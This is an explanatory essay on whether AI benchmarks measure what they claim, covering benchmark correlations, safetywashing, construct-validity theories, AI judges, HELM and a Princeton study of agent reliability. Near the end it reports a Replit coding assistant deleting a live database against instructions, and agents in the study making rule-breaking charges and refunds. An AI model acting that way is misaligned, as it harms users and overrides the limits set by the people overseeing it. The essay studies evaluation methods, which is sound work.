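An evaluator needs a fair number of systems to draw any of these conclusions. With 50 unrelated systems, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.02 to 0.53 for the correlation of 0.30 and 0.67 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.80, so they do not overlap. With 12 systems, the intervals would widen to −0.33 to 0.75 and 0.42 to 0.94, and the evaluator could not be confident that the correlations differ.

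### Score formats in real benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to real tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge and bias. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or depended too much on answer formatting, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

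Desai and colleagues examined how score format affects benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). The benchmarks use three formats: multiple choice, comparison of a free answer with an answer key, and grading by an AI judge. Sharing a format was a stronger predictor of a higher correlation between two benchmarks than being meant to measure the same concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between AI judges and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

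Capability benchmarks for different concepts often correlated as strongly as those for the same concept. Reasoning and knowledge, for example, were not clearly separable. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly.

The researchers also found benchmarks that seem misnamed. BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Across the models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, passed the same check, correlating much more strongly with other tests of excessive refusal than with tests of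 reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

The study's 11 concepts don't include robustness or flexibility, so it can't show whether tests of those properties would do better. It also doesn't control for general ability, which may account for much of the overlap among capability benchmarks. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, a weak correlation between two bias benchmarks may mean only that "bias" covers several different things. Still, anyone who publishes separate robustness and flexibility scores from tests in the same format should first check that the scores differ by more than chance.

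### Tests that track general capability

A test can also be misnamed because it mostly measures general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines safety benchmarks for this problem. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether deliberately or not.

"Safetywashing" combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation (about 71% among 26 chat models). It then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences in which an AI judge rates replies to 80 multi-turn questions. It was 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two replies.

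Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 0.815, and that the average correlation among their capability benchmarks was 0.675. MT-Bench therefore correlated with capability about as strongly as the two mathematics sections correlate with each other. A developer could raise a model's MT-Bench score by training a larger model, without working specifically on alignment.

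Some robustness scores would also fail this check. Among standard image classifiers, ImageNetV2 scores closely followed ordinary accuracy. A company that presented a higher ImageNetV2 score as a gain in robustness might therefore only have built a more accurate classifier.

A high correlation means that the benchmark adds little to what a capability score already shows. It doesn't prove that the benchmark's results are false, because more capable models may really be safer in some respects. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't necessarily show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave out random scores would also have a low correlation.

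Desai and colleagues asked the same question about more concepts and newer models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative. Models with higher capability scores tended to do worse on these benchmarks, so a developer could not have improved the scores just by making a model more capable.

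### Three accounts of validity

Most of this evidence is correlational, and psychologists have long disagreed about what correlations can establish. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a property gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of expected relations among properties and observable results. For robustness to wording, the network might include the expectations that assistants which cope with rewording also cope with typing errors, that training on varied messages improves both abilities, and that knowing more about kettles improves neither. A test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these expected relations.

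Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. If the shop wanted to let an assistant refuse refunds without involving staff, Messick and Kane would ask whether the assistant's robustness score justified that decision, and what would happen to customers if the score was misleading.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the strictest. It requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Two tests that correlate because both use multiple-choice questions would not meet this requirement, however high the correlation.

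Freiesleben argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks Borsboom's requires too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute instead of only behaving as if it did. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for a broad ability. Messick and Kane's account avoids that problem but barely specifies what the measured property is. It also makes validity depend on so many questions of use and ethics that it is hard to tell whether anyone has established it.

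A network defines the property. Freiesleben thinks language models suit this approach better than people do, because psychologists can give each volunteer only so many tests, whereas evaluators can run one model on hundreds of benchmarks. He recommends drawing the network first, then building benchmarks for its simplest tasks, checking whether the correlations match the expected relations, and revising the benchmarks or the network when they don't.

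Borsboom has objected that even strong correlations are never enough to show that a proxy measures what its name says. Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, the expected correlations should appear among its effects, so checking them is at least necessary. If no such cause exists, a good match with the expected correlations still gives some justification for using the name.

The objection is stronger for robustness than this reply suggests, because two robustness scores can correlate even when training for one does little to improve the other, as with the image classifiers trained on brightness changes. A network made only of correlations would not show this. Evaluators can keep Cronbach and Meehl's approach and meet much of the objection by including experimental results among the expected relations, as in the prediction about training on varied messages.

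A mismatch doesn't show whether the test or the network of expected relations is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark designers are only beginning to adopt careful validation. But an evaluator who can revise either one can make almost any test look valid. Writing down the expected relations before seeing the scores makes that harder. Freiesleben's worked example is reasoning, for which psychologists have a well-supported network. Evaluators of robustness would have to write most of theirs from scratch.

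### Matching the evidence to the claim

A shop has to choose an AI assistant without a complete theory of robustness, and it may not need one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim someone wants to make and work out what evidence it requires. They quote Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

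The framework separates claims about results that people can measure directly from claims about properties that they can't. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. Three claims about the returns assistant might compare as follows.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It decides correctly on 88% of messages with three typing errors | The test messages cover the relevant cases, and the result holds in the conditions the claim refers to |
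| It will make few mistakes with live customers next month | In addition, test scores predict mistakes with live customers |
| It is robust to the way people write | In addition, the score correlates with other robustness measures, differs from measures of other properties, and covers the different parts of robustness |

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the framework to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which supports a claim about accuracy on questions of that kind. A claim about general reasoning has much weaker support. It is unclear whether a high score reflects reasoning or specialist knowledge, and the paper that introduced the benchmark did not compare GPQA scores with scores on other reasoning tests or check whether GPQA scores predict later performance.

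The framework's main advantage is that a test with serious limitations can still support a narrow claim. The shop can use the 88% without settling what robustness is. However, the framework doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of the evidence for GPQA as subjective. A company could also make only the narrow claim in its documentation but give the test a broad name, and most buyers will remember the name.

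### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Many benchmark papers lack the evidence that a broad name requires. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what it set out to measure | 78.2% |
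| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with other benchmarks for similar properties | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Easily obtained data supplied all the questions in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of them in another 27.0%.

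The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers whose only evidence was that they used realistic tasks. Only about a third had the comparison with similar benchmarks that convergent evidence requires. The reviewers' judgements also varied. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. If a check is missing, readers can't tell whether the benchmark is valid.

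### AI judges that miss relevant changes

In about 17% of the benchmarks in that review, an AI judge (a language model that grades another system's answers) did at least some of the scoring. The validity of those scores depends on the judge as well as the questions.

Researchers have often checked whether judges ignore irrelevant changes, such as the length or layout of an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, also checked whether judges notice relevant ones. Seven judges decided whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims, and three people labelled the edits without knowing which sentence was the original. Some edits changed only the style, clause order or formatting. Others made the claim broader, for instance by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins, or more forceful,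 for instance by deleting "may".

With thresholds set so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits, the judges kept their verdicts on an average of 94.5% of those edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the relevant edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, on 9.3%. All seven changed their verdicts more often when an edit made a claim broader (38.3% on average) than when it made a claim more forceful (26.2%).

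A judge like this can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose a perturbation causes an assistant to overstate the evidence in 20 of 100 previously sound answers. False alarms aside, a judge that detects 32% of such changes would record a drop of about six percentage points instead of 20.

The 31.9% partly reflects the choice of threshold. A judge that changed its verdict more readily would catch more relevant edits but also react to more irrelevant ones. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models, so larger ones might do better. The three human labelers often disagreed about whether adding an explanatory phrase changed a claim, so Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit that made sentences longer.

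Agreement with human ratings is the usual evidence for a judge, but it can be misleading. Chen and colleagues trained a program on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It picked the same reply as the human voters in 67.4% of comparisons from MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. A judge with similar agreement might therefore be responding to little more than appearance. People may also prefer longer replies, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

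Replacing the judge with a fixed rule doesn't remove the problem. Caban describes a program that accepts any answer containing "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. It would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so its verdict is perfectly repeatable but wrong. Caban also cites measurements by Gurram in which a grader that searched for matching text agreed with people hardly better than chance (0.049, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement with people was 0.567 for a single AI judge and 0.432 for a panel of three, while two people agreed with each other at 0.835.

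### Errors at several stages

An agent benchmark can have faults in its tasks, its simulated users and its graders all at once. Caban proposes a formula for how these add up. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the validity of each stage, from 0 to 1, then

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

If a test lost 30% of its validity in the tasks, 20% in the simulated users and 25% in the grading, it would keep at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). These three losses are hypothetical.

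Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. The formula assumes that the faults at each stage are independent. If models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the answers, they may share biases, and the true validity could be lower than the formula gives.

Caban derived V₁ and V₂ for several benchmarks from other people's studies. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, so Caban set V₁ at 0.62. V₂ came from a study that compared results with simulated and real users. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, which gives V₂ values of 0.88 and 0.80. But that study covered τ-bench's retail tasks, so V₁ and V₂ describe different parts of the benchmark.

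Caban could not compute a total for any of the four benchmarks because V₃, defined as agreement between graders, was never available. Three of the benchmarks grade with a single fixed rule, so there is no second grader to compare. The fourth uses an AI judge for some tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of that judge with people.

Even with all three values, the product would be hard to interpret. The V₁ for SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, is 0.59 because better test cases changed 41% of its leaderboard. The share of tasks that an idle agent passes is a different kind of quantity, and multiplying either by a gap between real and simulated users doesn't give a share of anything. The formula is more useful as a reminder to check every stage than for calculating a result.

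For robustness, an evaluator should also check whether the grader makes errors at the same rate before and after the perturbation. A grader that wrongly fails 5% of answers in both conditions will barely change the measured drop in score. A grader that looks for the word "refund" is a bigger problem if rewording the customer's message leads the assistant to write "money back" instead, because the score would then drop even though the assistant's answers were still correct.

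### Human tests given to models

Tests that psychologists have already validated may still need validating for AI systems, because the evidence for them comes from people. Freiesleben points out that some of the conditions for validity depend on who takes the test. Language models train on huge collections of text that may include the test questions, so a high score may show only that a model has memorised the answers.

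Abilities may also be related differently in AI models than in people. In the standard theory of human cognitive abilities, people who reason well tend to have good working memory. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory. If so, at least one of the tests measures something different in models, or the two abilities are related differently in them.

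Tests for people also allow for human limits. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score may not predict its performance on problems with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Exams for people also seldom test robustness to wording by asking the same question in several ways, because a person who understands one wording will usually understand the others.

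There is still no convergent evidence that the card-sorting test measures flexibility in models. The small study of ten newer models found no clear relation between their scores on the test and how well they coped with a change of task in conversation.

Freiesleben still recommends starting from the human network, because people will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever an evaluator intends. That is a good reason to use human theories to decide what to check, but the evaluator still has to do the checks. Freiesleben's paper is a philosophical argument and reports no new test data.

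### Predicting failures in use

The most useful evidence for a robustness score would be that systems with higher scores later fail less often in use. Desai and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Caban did not follow deployed systems to check this. Bean and colleagues' review found that fewer than a third of benchmark papers made even a comparison with a more realistic setting. Caban cites Meimandi and colleagues' review of 84 papers on AI agents, in which 83% of the papers reported technical performance but only 15% combined it with a human-centred evaluation.

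The closest result comes from the τ-bench study behind Caban's figures, in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Tests with simulated customers can therefore misjudge how agents perform with real people, but the study did not measure whether a robustness score predicts later failures.

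A direct study would score many assistants for robustness before shops start using them, then count the assistants' mistakes over several months. Salaudeen and colleagues list several ways such a study can go wrong, each of which could affect the shops.

- If the count includes only complaints, it will miss most undeserved refunds, because customers who receive them seldom complain. Staff would have to check a random sample of decisions.
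- If staff know the scores, they may watch the low-scoring assistants more closely and so find more of their mistakes. The score would then seem to predict failures better than it does.
- If shops use only assistants with high scores, the remaining differences may be too small to show a relation. Suppose that scores and later accuracy correlate at 0.6 across all the candidates and both follow a bell curve. Among the top-scoring half, the correlation would be only about 0.41.

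The study would also have to show that the robustness score predicts something that ordinary accuracy doesn't. Suppose accuracy correlates with later mistakes at −0.60, the robustness score correlates with them at −0.50, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.72 (all invented figures). Once the evaluator controls for accuracy, the robustness score's correlation with later mistakes shrinks to about −0.12. A shop that already knew each assistant's accuracy would therefore gain very little from the robustness score, even though it looks useful by itself.

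## Two evaluations that report several metrics together

To find out what a robustness score adds to accuracy, an evaluator has to measure both on the same tasks. A team at Stanford University did this for language models in 2022, and a team at Princeton University did it for agents in 2026. Each published a profile, a set of metrics reported separately, although the Princeton team also calculated an overall score.

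### HELM's seven metrics

Before 2022, developers mostly chose their own tests, so few models had comparable results. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. HELM has 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language, such as judging whether an English film review is positive. The average model previously had results for only 17.9% of these scenarios, and HELM raised the share to 96.0%. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees to AI companies and about 19,500 hours of processor time.

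For each scenario, the researchers measured as many of these seven metrics as they could.

| Metric | What HELM measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers, or the nearest equivalent for the task |
| Calibration | Gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy in the worst case across small changes to the text |
| Fairness | Accuracy in the worst case after changes such as a different dialect |
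| Bias | How unevenly the model's text mentions social groups or links them to stereotypes |
| Toxicity | Share of the model's texts that an automatic detector flags |
| Efficiency | Energy, emissions and running time |

They covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations. Most of the other 14 made no sense, since a model that only picks an answer option can't write anything toxic. They mainly chose metrics they could compute by sending text to a model and reading its output. They listed reliability among the properties that require knowledge of the wider system, and did not measure it.

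To test robustness, the researchers used a program to make mild changes that real users make, such as common misspellings and odd capital letters. A model's score on each question was its worst result across the changed versions. For two scenarios, the researchers also used contrast sets, in which people had edited the text so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignores every change would fail these. On film reviews, misspellings only slightly reduced many models' accuracy, but GLM, one of the most accurate, lost more than 8% on the contrast set.

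Running time is hard to measure fairly because a customer's wait depends on the provider's hardware and on how many other people are using it. HELM therefore reports one running time with the effect of queues removed, and another that assumes the same hardware and software for every model. The first suits customers. The second suits researchers comparing models, but it can be calculated only when a model's design is public.

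### How HELM's metrics related to one another

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very closely correlated in every scenario, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 led on all three. Liang and colleagues attribute the correlation partly to how they measured robustness and fairness. Their robustness score is accuracy on the changed text. It isn't adjusted for accuracy on the original text, as the share of accuracy retained would be, so more accurate models tend to score higher even if they lose just as large a share of their accuracy.

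Exceptions included TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and BLOOM, an open model. TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but misspellings and similar changes cut this to 38.9%, or 54% of its baseline. BLOOM ranked considerably higher for robustness than for accuracy.

Another exception came from a task of detecting toxic comments. Meta's OPT looked equally accurate for both groups, correctly classifying 51.3% of comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% of those that mentioned White people. Its worst-case scores were 8.8% and 24.3%, respectively. These scores can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because a comment counts as correct only if the model gets every version right. A model that guessed independently on each of three versions would get all three right only 12.5% of the time. Guessing may explain much of the drop, but it doesn't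 explain why the drop was larger for comments that mentioned Black people.

The other metrics had no consistent relationship. Of two sets of common-sense questions, more accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was above 0.85. Models with better fairness scores tended to show more gender bias in the text they generated. Across all 30 models there was no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency, although within a family of models the larger ones were more accurate and less efficient.

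HELM's robustness scores do not capture the effect of prompt format, which can be large. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each answer option had its own prompt, and 30.2%, close to guessing, when one prompt listed all the options, as in an exam. The evaluator chooses the format before perturbing any inputs, so each robustness score applies to only one format. A different format could have changed both the baseline score and the drop under perturbation.

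### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues modeled their study on HELM but measured a property it left out, agent reliability, which they define as how dependable a system is when it acts through tools. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an agent, or what range of tasks and conditions a reliability claim should cover. They instead measure four concerns that recur in the safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial machinery.

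| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
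| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data and tool formats change |
| | Wording | Accuracy kept when the instructions are in other words |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these at once, from the squared gap between confidence and result |
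| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the breaches are when they occur |

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Agents built on these models attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each benchmark had its own way of giving the model tools, and both ran on software from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Lassiter and Bent describe as an attempt to standardise agent evaluation across nine benchmarks.

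Every agent tried each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with tool faults and with altered formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules.

The Brier score shows why predictability needs more than one metric. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The first always reports 70% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the failures. The second reports 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails. The study's formula is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which gives the first agent 0.79 and the second 0.97.

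### Working the consistency formula

If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails. If each run has a 50% chance of success, the score approaches 0 as the number of runs increases.

Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1 on every task and 1 overall. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task. Over very many runs, its p̂ for each task approaches 0.6 and its score approaches (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

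With only five runs, however, the second agent scores 0.232 on average. The runs often agree by luck, as this table shows.

| Result of five runs | Share of tasks | Score for each task |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 8.8% | 1.00 |
| Four the same, one different | 33.6% | 0.36 |
| Three against two | 57.6% | 0.04 |

The squaring causes the gap, because a p̂ that lands above or below 0.6 by chance changes the score by unequal amounts, and these don't cancel out. If C is the long-run score and K the number of runs, the expected result is

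C + (1 − C)/K.

For the second agent that is 0.04 + 0.96/5, or 0.232. With 50 runs it would be about 0.059. An evaluator can correct for this on average by multiplying the observed score by the number of runs, K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. This turns 0.232 back into 0.04 and would turn an observed 0.60 into 0.50. Because every agent in the study had five runs, luck inflates all the scores by the same formula and should not favour one agent over another.

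The same two agents differ widely on two simpler measures, the share of tasks solved at least once in five tries and the share solved in all five. The first agent scores 60% on both, while the second scores 99% on the first measure and 8% on the second.

Consistency isn't entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent with 95% accuracy can't have a long-run consistency below 0.81, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary more, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. The score also counts repeated failure as consistent. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on the hardest questions than on easier ones, probably because they failed the hardest ones every time.

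Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an earlier preprint, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint may not match those in the 2026 conference version.

### Three ratios and a gentle fault test

The three robustness metrics are retained shares capped at 1, with Acc₀ as the baseline accuracy:

fault robustness = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

environment robustness = min(Acc_format / Acc₀, 1)

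wording robustness = min(Acc_reworded / Acc₀, 1).

For the fault test, the harness interfered with one tool call in five. Three-quarters of the faults were timeouts, server errors or "too many requests" messages, and the rest included lost connections and incomplete data. This sounds severe, but most of these faults probably never reached the agent. In the paper's outline of the program, the software around the tool makes up to three further attempts by itself, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three fail, which happens in

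0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. If a task takes 20 calls, about two-thirds of runs would contain no visible fault. The paper's text describes these retries as the agent's own, so the outline may simplify what the researchers ran. If it is accurate, a high fault score partly reflects retries that the agent did not make.

The format changes renamed fields, switched times from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and wrapped replies in an extra layer of structure. On GAIA they also altered the question, with additions such as "please" and "thank you", so the tests of environment changes and wording changes overlap there.

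GPT-4o wrote the rewordings in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The paper describes a filter for stray formatting and very short texts, but doesn't mention anyone checking that the rewordings kept their meaning. One printed example changes "3 checked bags" to "a few bags with me". It still gives the total as three, but no longer says that the passenger wants to check them in. The example comes from a different setting from the main results, but a similar error in the main setting would count against an agent for booking exactly what the customer asked for.

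### The overall score

The study averages the metrics within each dimension and then averages three of the four dimensions:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

The Brier score is the only predictability metric in the total, so it makes up a third of it. Outcome consistency makes up a ninth, as does each of the three robustness ratios.

The researchers leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate condition that an agent has to meet. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a breach by the average severity of those breaches, then subtract the result from one. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and does the worst possible harm on the other 1% would score 0.99, and including that score would raise most averages.

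### What changed over two years of models

Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's narrower range of actions makes steady behaviour easier, but say other differences between the benchmarks may also contribute.

Part of the flat trend comes from how the score is calculated. Fault and environment robustness make up two-ninths of the total and were already close to their ceiling for most models. The consistency score also rises less for the same improvement when success rates are near 50%. An agent whose chance of success on every task goes from 50% to 70% gains 0.16 in long-run consistency, while one that goes from 70% to 90% gains 0.48. Comparing the slopes of overall reliability and accuracy therefore gives weaker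 evidence than the individual results.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest, so agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again. Agents also chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in varying order. For example, a returns assistant might look up the purchase, check the policy and pay the refund in one run, but check the policy first in the next. The two runs score 1 for their mix of actions, which is identical, but 0.33 for sequence, because only one of the three actions is in the same position.

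Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

Rewording remained a problem on GAIA, where several leading models lost a good deal of accuracy, though most coped with it on τ-bench. The researchers call it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but do worse when a request is rephrased. This may be partly because the fault test was mild. The researchers also point out that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search and lead the agent further astray at each step.

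Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although agents on τ-bench were still badly overconfident. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. A user of an agent that can't tell them apart might know that it is right about 70% of the time but not which answers to check. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and the most common breach was making wrong charges and refunds.

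### Removing faulty tasks

The τ-bench results come from 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues also compared results with and without the faulty tasks. Removing them raised accuracy substantially and improved predictability and safety for almost every agent, but it did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.

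The improvement in predictability makes sense, because a wrong answer key can make an agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent solves every task and reports 95% confidence, but the key is wrong for a fifth of the tasks. Its measured accuracy will be 80%, so it will appear overconfident by 15 points when it was in fact underconfident by 5. A wrong key can leave consistency unchanged, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times is marked wrong five times and still gets a consistency score of 1 for the task. An evaluator who looked only at consistency would have had no sign that nearly half the tasks were faulty.

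### Limits of the Princeton study

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks is a small sample even of airline customer service. If an agent solves 70% of 26 randomly chosen tasks, the margin of error on its success rate for similar tasks is about 18 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. Running the same tasks five times doesn't reduce this margin much. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark, and say that another could give different results.

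They acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective, and that using a language model to judge safety introduces that model's errors. They also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever possible. An agent that works best at a higher temperature may be less consistent in use than in the study. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran with their default settings, which makes their consistency hard to compare with that of other models.

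The paper opens with real failures, including a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. The researchers argue that their metrics could have given warning, for example by revealing that the chatbot was overconfident. They did not test either system, so the argument shows which metrics are relevant to such failures, but not that a low score would have predicted them.

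### When consistency conflicts with flexibility

Some users don't want an agent to behave the same way every time. Someone who asks twice for birthday party ideas wants a new list the second time, and a tool that repeated its first list would score well on consistency but be nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection themselves and extend it to sequences of actions. An agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit but may adapt less well than one that tries different routes. Training for consistency could also discourage the exploration that leads a model to better strategies.

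They reply that consistency is desirable only in some uses, so people can change the weights, leave out a metric or treat it only as information. For creative work with no fixed answer, they suggest dropping the two metrics for actions. For example, a hypothetical agent scores 0.9 for outcomes, 0.3 for actions and 0.6 for resources. Dropping the action metrics raises its consistency from 0.60 to 0.75 and its overall reliability by 0.05.

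This is a reasonable answer for someone choosing an agent for one purpose. But it makes overall scores harder to compare, since two companies that drop different metrics no longer report the same quantity. It also leaves flexibility unmeasured. None of the twelve metrics scores an agent on handling a rule or task it wasn't prepared for, and removing a penalty for varied behaviour doesn't show that the variation is useful.

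The conflict is narrower than it appears, because the action metrics compare runs under identical conditions. A returns assistant that changes its steps when a product recall arrives loses no points if it handled ordinary returns consistently before the recall and handles recalls consistently afterwards. The study doesn't test whether agents whose steps vary under identical conditions also adapt better to change. An evaluator could test this by measuring how much the order of actions varies over several runs, then changing a rule and recording which agents recover fastest.

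## Turning several metrics into a decision

A shop that has assistants' scores for accuracy, robustness and flexibility still has to decide how much of one it would give up for another. Every rule for combining the scores implies an answer, and two reasonable rules can lead to different choices of assistant.

Suppose the shop is choosing between two new returns assistants, A and B. Here, accuracy is the share of ordinary messages an assistant decides correctly. Robustness is the share of that accuracy it keeps on messages with unusual wording. Flexibility is the share of the first 100 messages after a rule change that it decides correctly.

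| | Accuracy | Robustness | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Assistant B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

### Six rules applied to two assistants

| Rule | What it assumes about trading one property for another | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Nothing, because the reader decides | No choice |
| Weighted average, with equal weights | A point gained on one metric makes up for a point lost on another | A, by 0.700 to 0.693 |
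| Geometric mean | A 1% gain on one metric roughly makes up for a 1% loss on another | B, by 0.693 to 0.680 |
| Minimum thresholds | Nothing makes up for a score below the minimum | B, if the minimum for robustness is 0.60 |
| Systems that no other beats on every metric | Nothing, because the rule removes only systems that are worse throughout | Both stay |
| Average win rate | Only the order on each metric matters, not the size of the lead | A, which wins on two metrics of three |

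In the weighted average, a given gain in robustness counts the same whether a system starts from 0.9 or 0.1. A small change in the weights would also erase A's lead. If robustness counts for 36% of the total instead of 33%, and the other metrics share the rest equally, B moves narrowly ahead.

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. For A, that is the cube root of 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.70. If A's robustness fell by 0.010, or 2%, its accuracy would have to rise by about 2%, or 0.018, to make up for it. The geometric mean therefore penalises uneven scores, and a zero on any metric makes the total zero. It suits properties that are all essential, but it may be too harsh if unusual messages are rare.

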